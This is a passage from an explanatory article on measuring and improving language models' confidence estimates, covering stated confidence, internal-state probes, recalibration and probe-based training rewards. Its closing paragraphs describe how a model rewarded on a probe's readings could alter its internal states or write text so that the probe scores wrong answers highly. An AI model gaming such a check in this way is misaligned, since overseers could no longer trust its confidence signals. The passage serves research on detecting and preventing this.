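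Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B without success. In their longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. They had done little tuning, and they started from a chat model, whereas Damani and colleagues started from a base model. Reinforcement has few chances to reward low confidence if the model almost never states it. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

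### Choosing a method

The first thing to check is how well the model's stated confidence scores rank its answers on a few hundred graded questions of the kind it will face. If the ranking is good and the only aim is to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human, asking the model for its confidence is enough, because the scale of the scores doesn't affect which answers fall in that tenth.

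Recalibration becomes necessary when a decision depends on a confidence score. On the test that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The forecasting model was right 44% of the time when it said 0.75. If it answered in those cases, it would lose an average of 1.24 points per answer (0.44 − 3 × 0.56).

A probe is worth using when a model's stated confidence ranks its answers poorly and its internal states rank them well. Before training, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers, and rescaling would still leave nearly all of them with about the same score. For a closed model, repeated sampling is the obvious substitute. A probe on a different, open model may also work, since the evidence on privileged access suggests that another model's internal states often predict success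 about as well as the model's own.

Probes need retesting on every new kind of question, for ranking and calibration separately. When Xi and colleagues moved their trivia probe to maths problems, it still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. Qwen got 94% of those problems right, compared with 73% of the questions used to set the probe's scale. On SimpleQA the ranking got worse instead, with an AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.948 on TriviaQA. Good results on the original questions don't guarantee good results on new ones. Among 40 versions of the Ministral probe that did almost equally well on TriviaQA, the worst had an ECE of 0.217 on SimpleQA.

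Training on an internal signal could also make it less reliable. If a model is rewarded whenever a probe of its internal states gives a high reading, training can change those states until the reading is high for wrong answers too. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether training a model to state its internal confidence would sharpen or degrade the signal. Self-distillation carries less of this risk than a reward computed during training, because researchers fix the probe's estimates before training starts and the model can't raise them by changing its states.

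In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a reward to train Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims in its own writing. They applied the probes to the states of a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change how those states were computed. The model could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly. The full system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer initially. The rest depended on probes flagging claims for it to reconsider.

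Evidence from a different task, reducing toxic language, suggests the damage isn't inevitable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the training method determined whether the original probe kept working, and that new probes trained afterwards detected toxicity well. This may not hold for factual errors such as a wrong date, which usually can't be recognized from the text alone, as toxicity can. Anyone who trains a model on a probe's readings should therefore keep a set of independently checked answers out of the training, and use it to test both the old probe and a new one.
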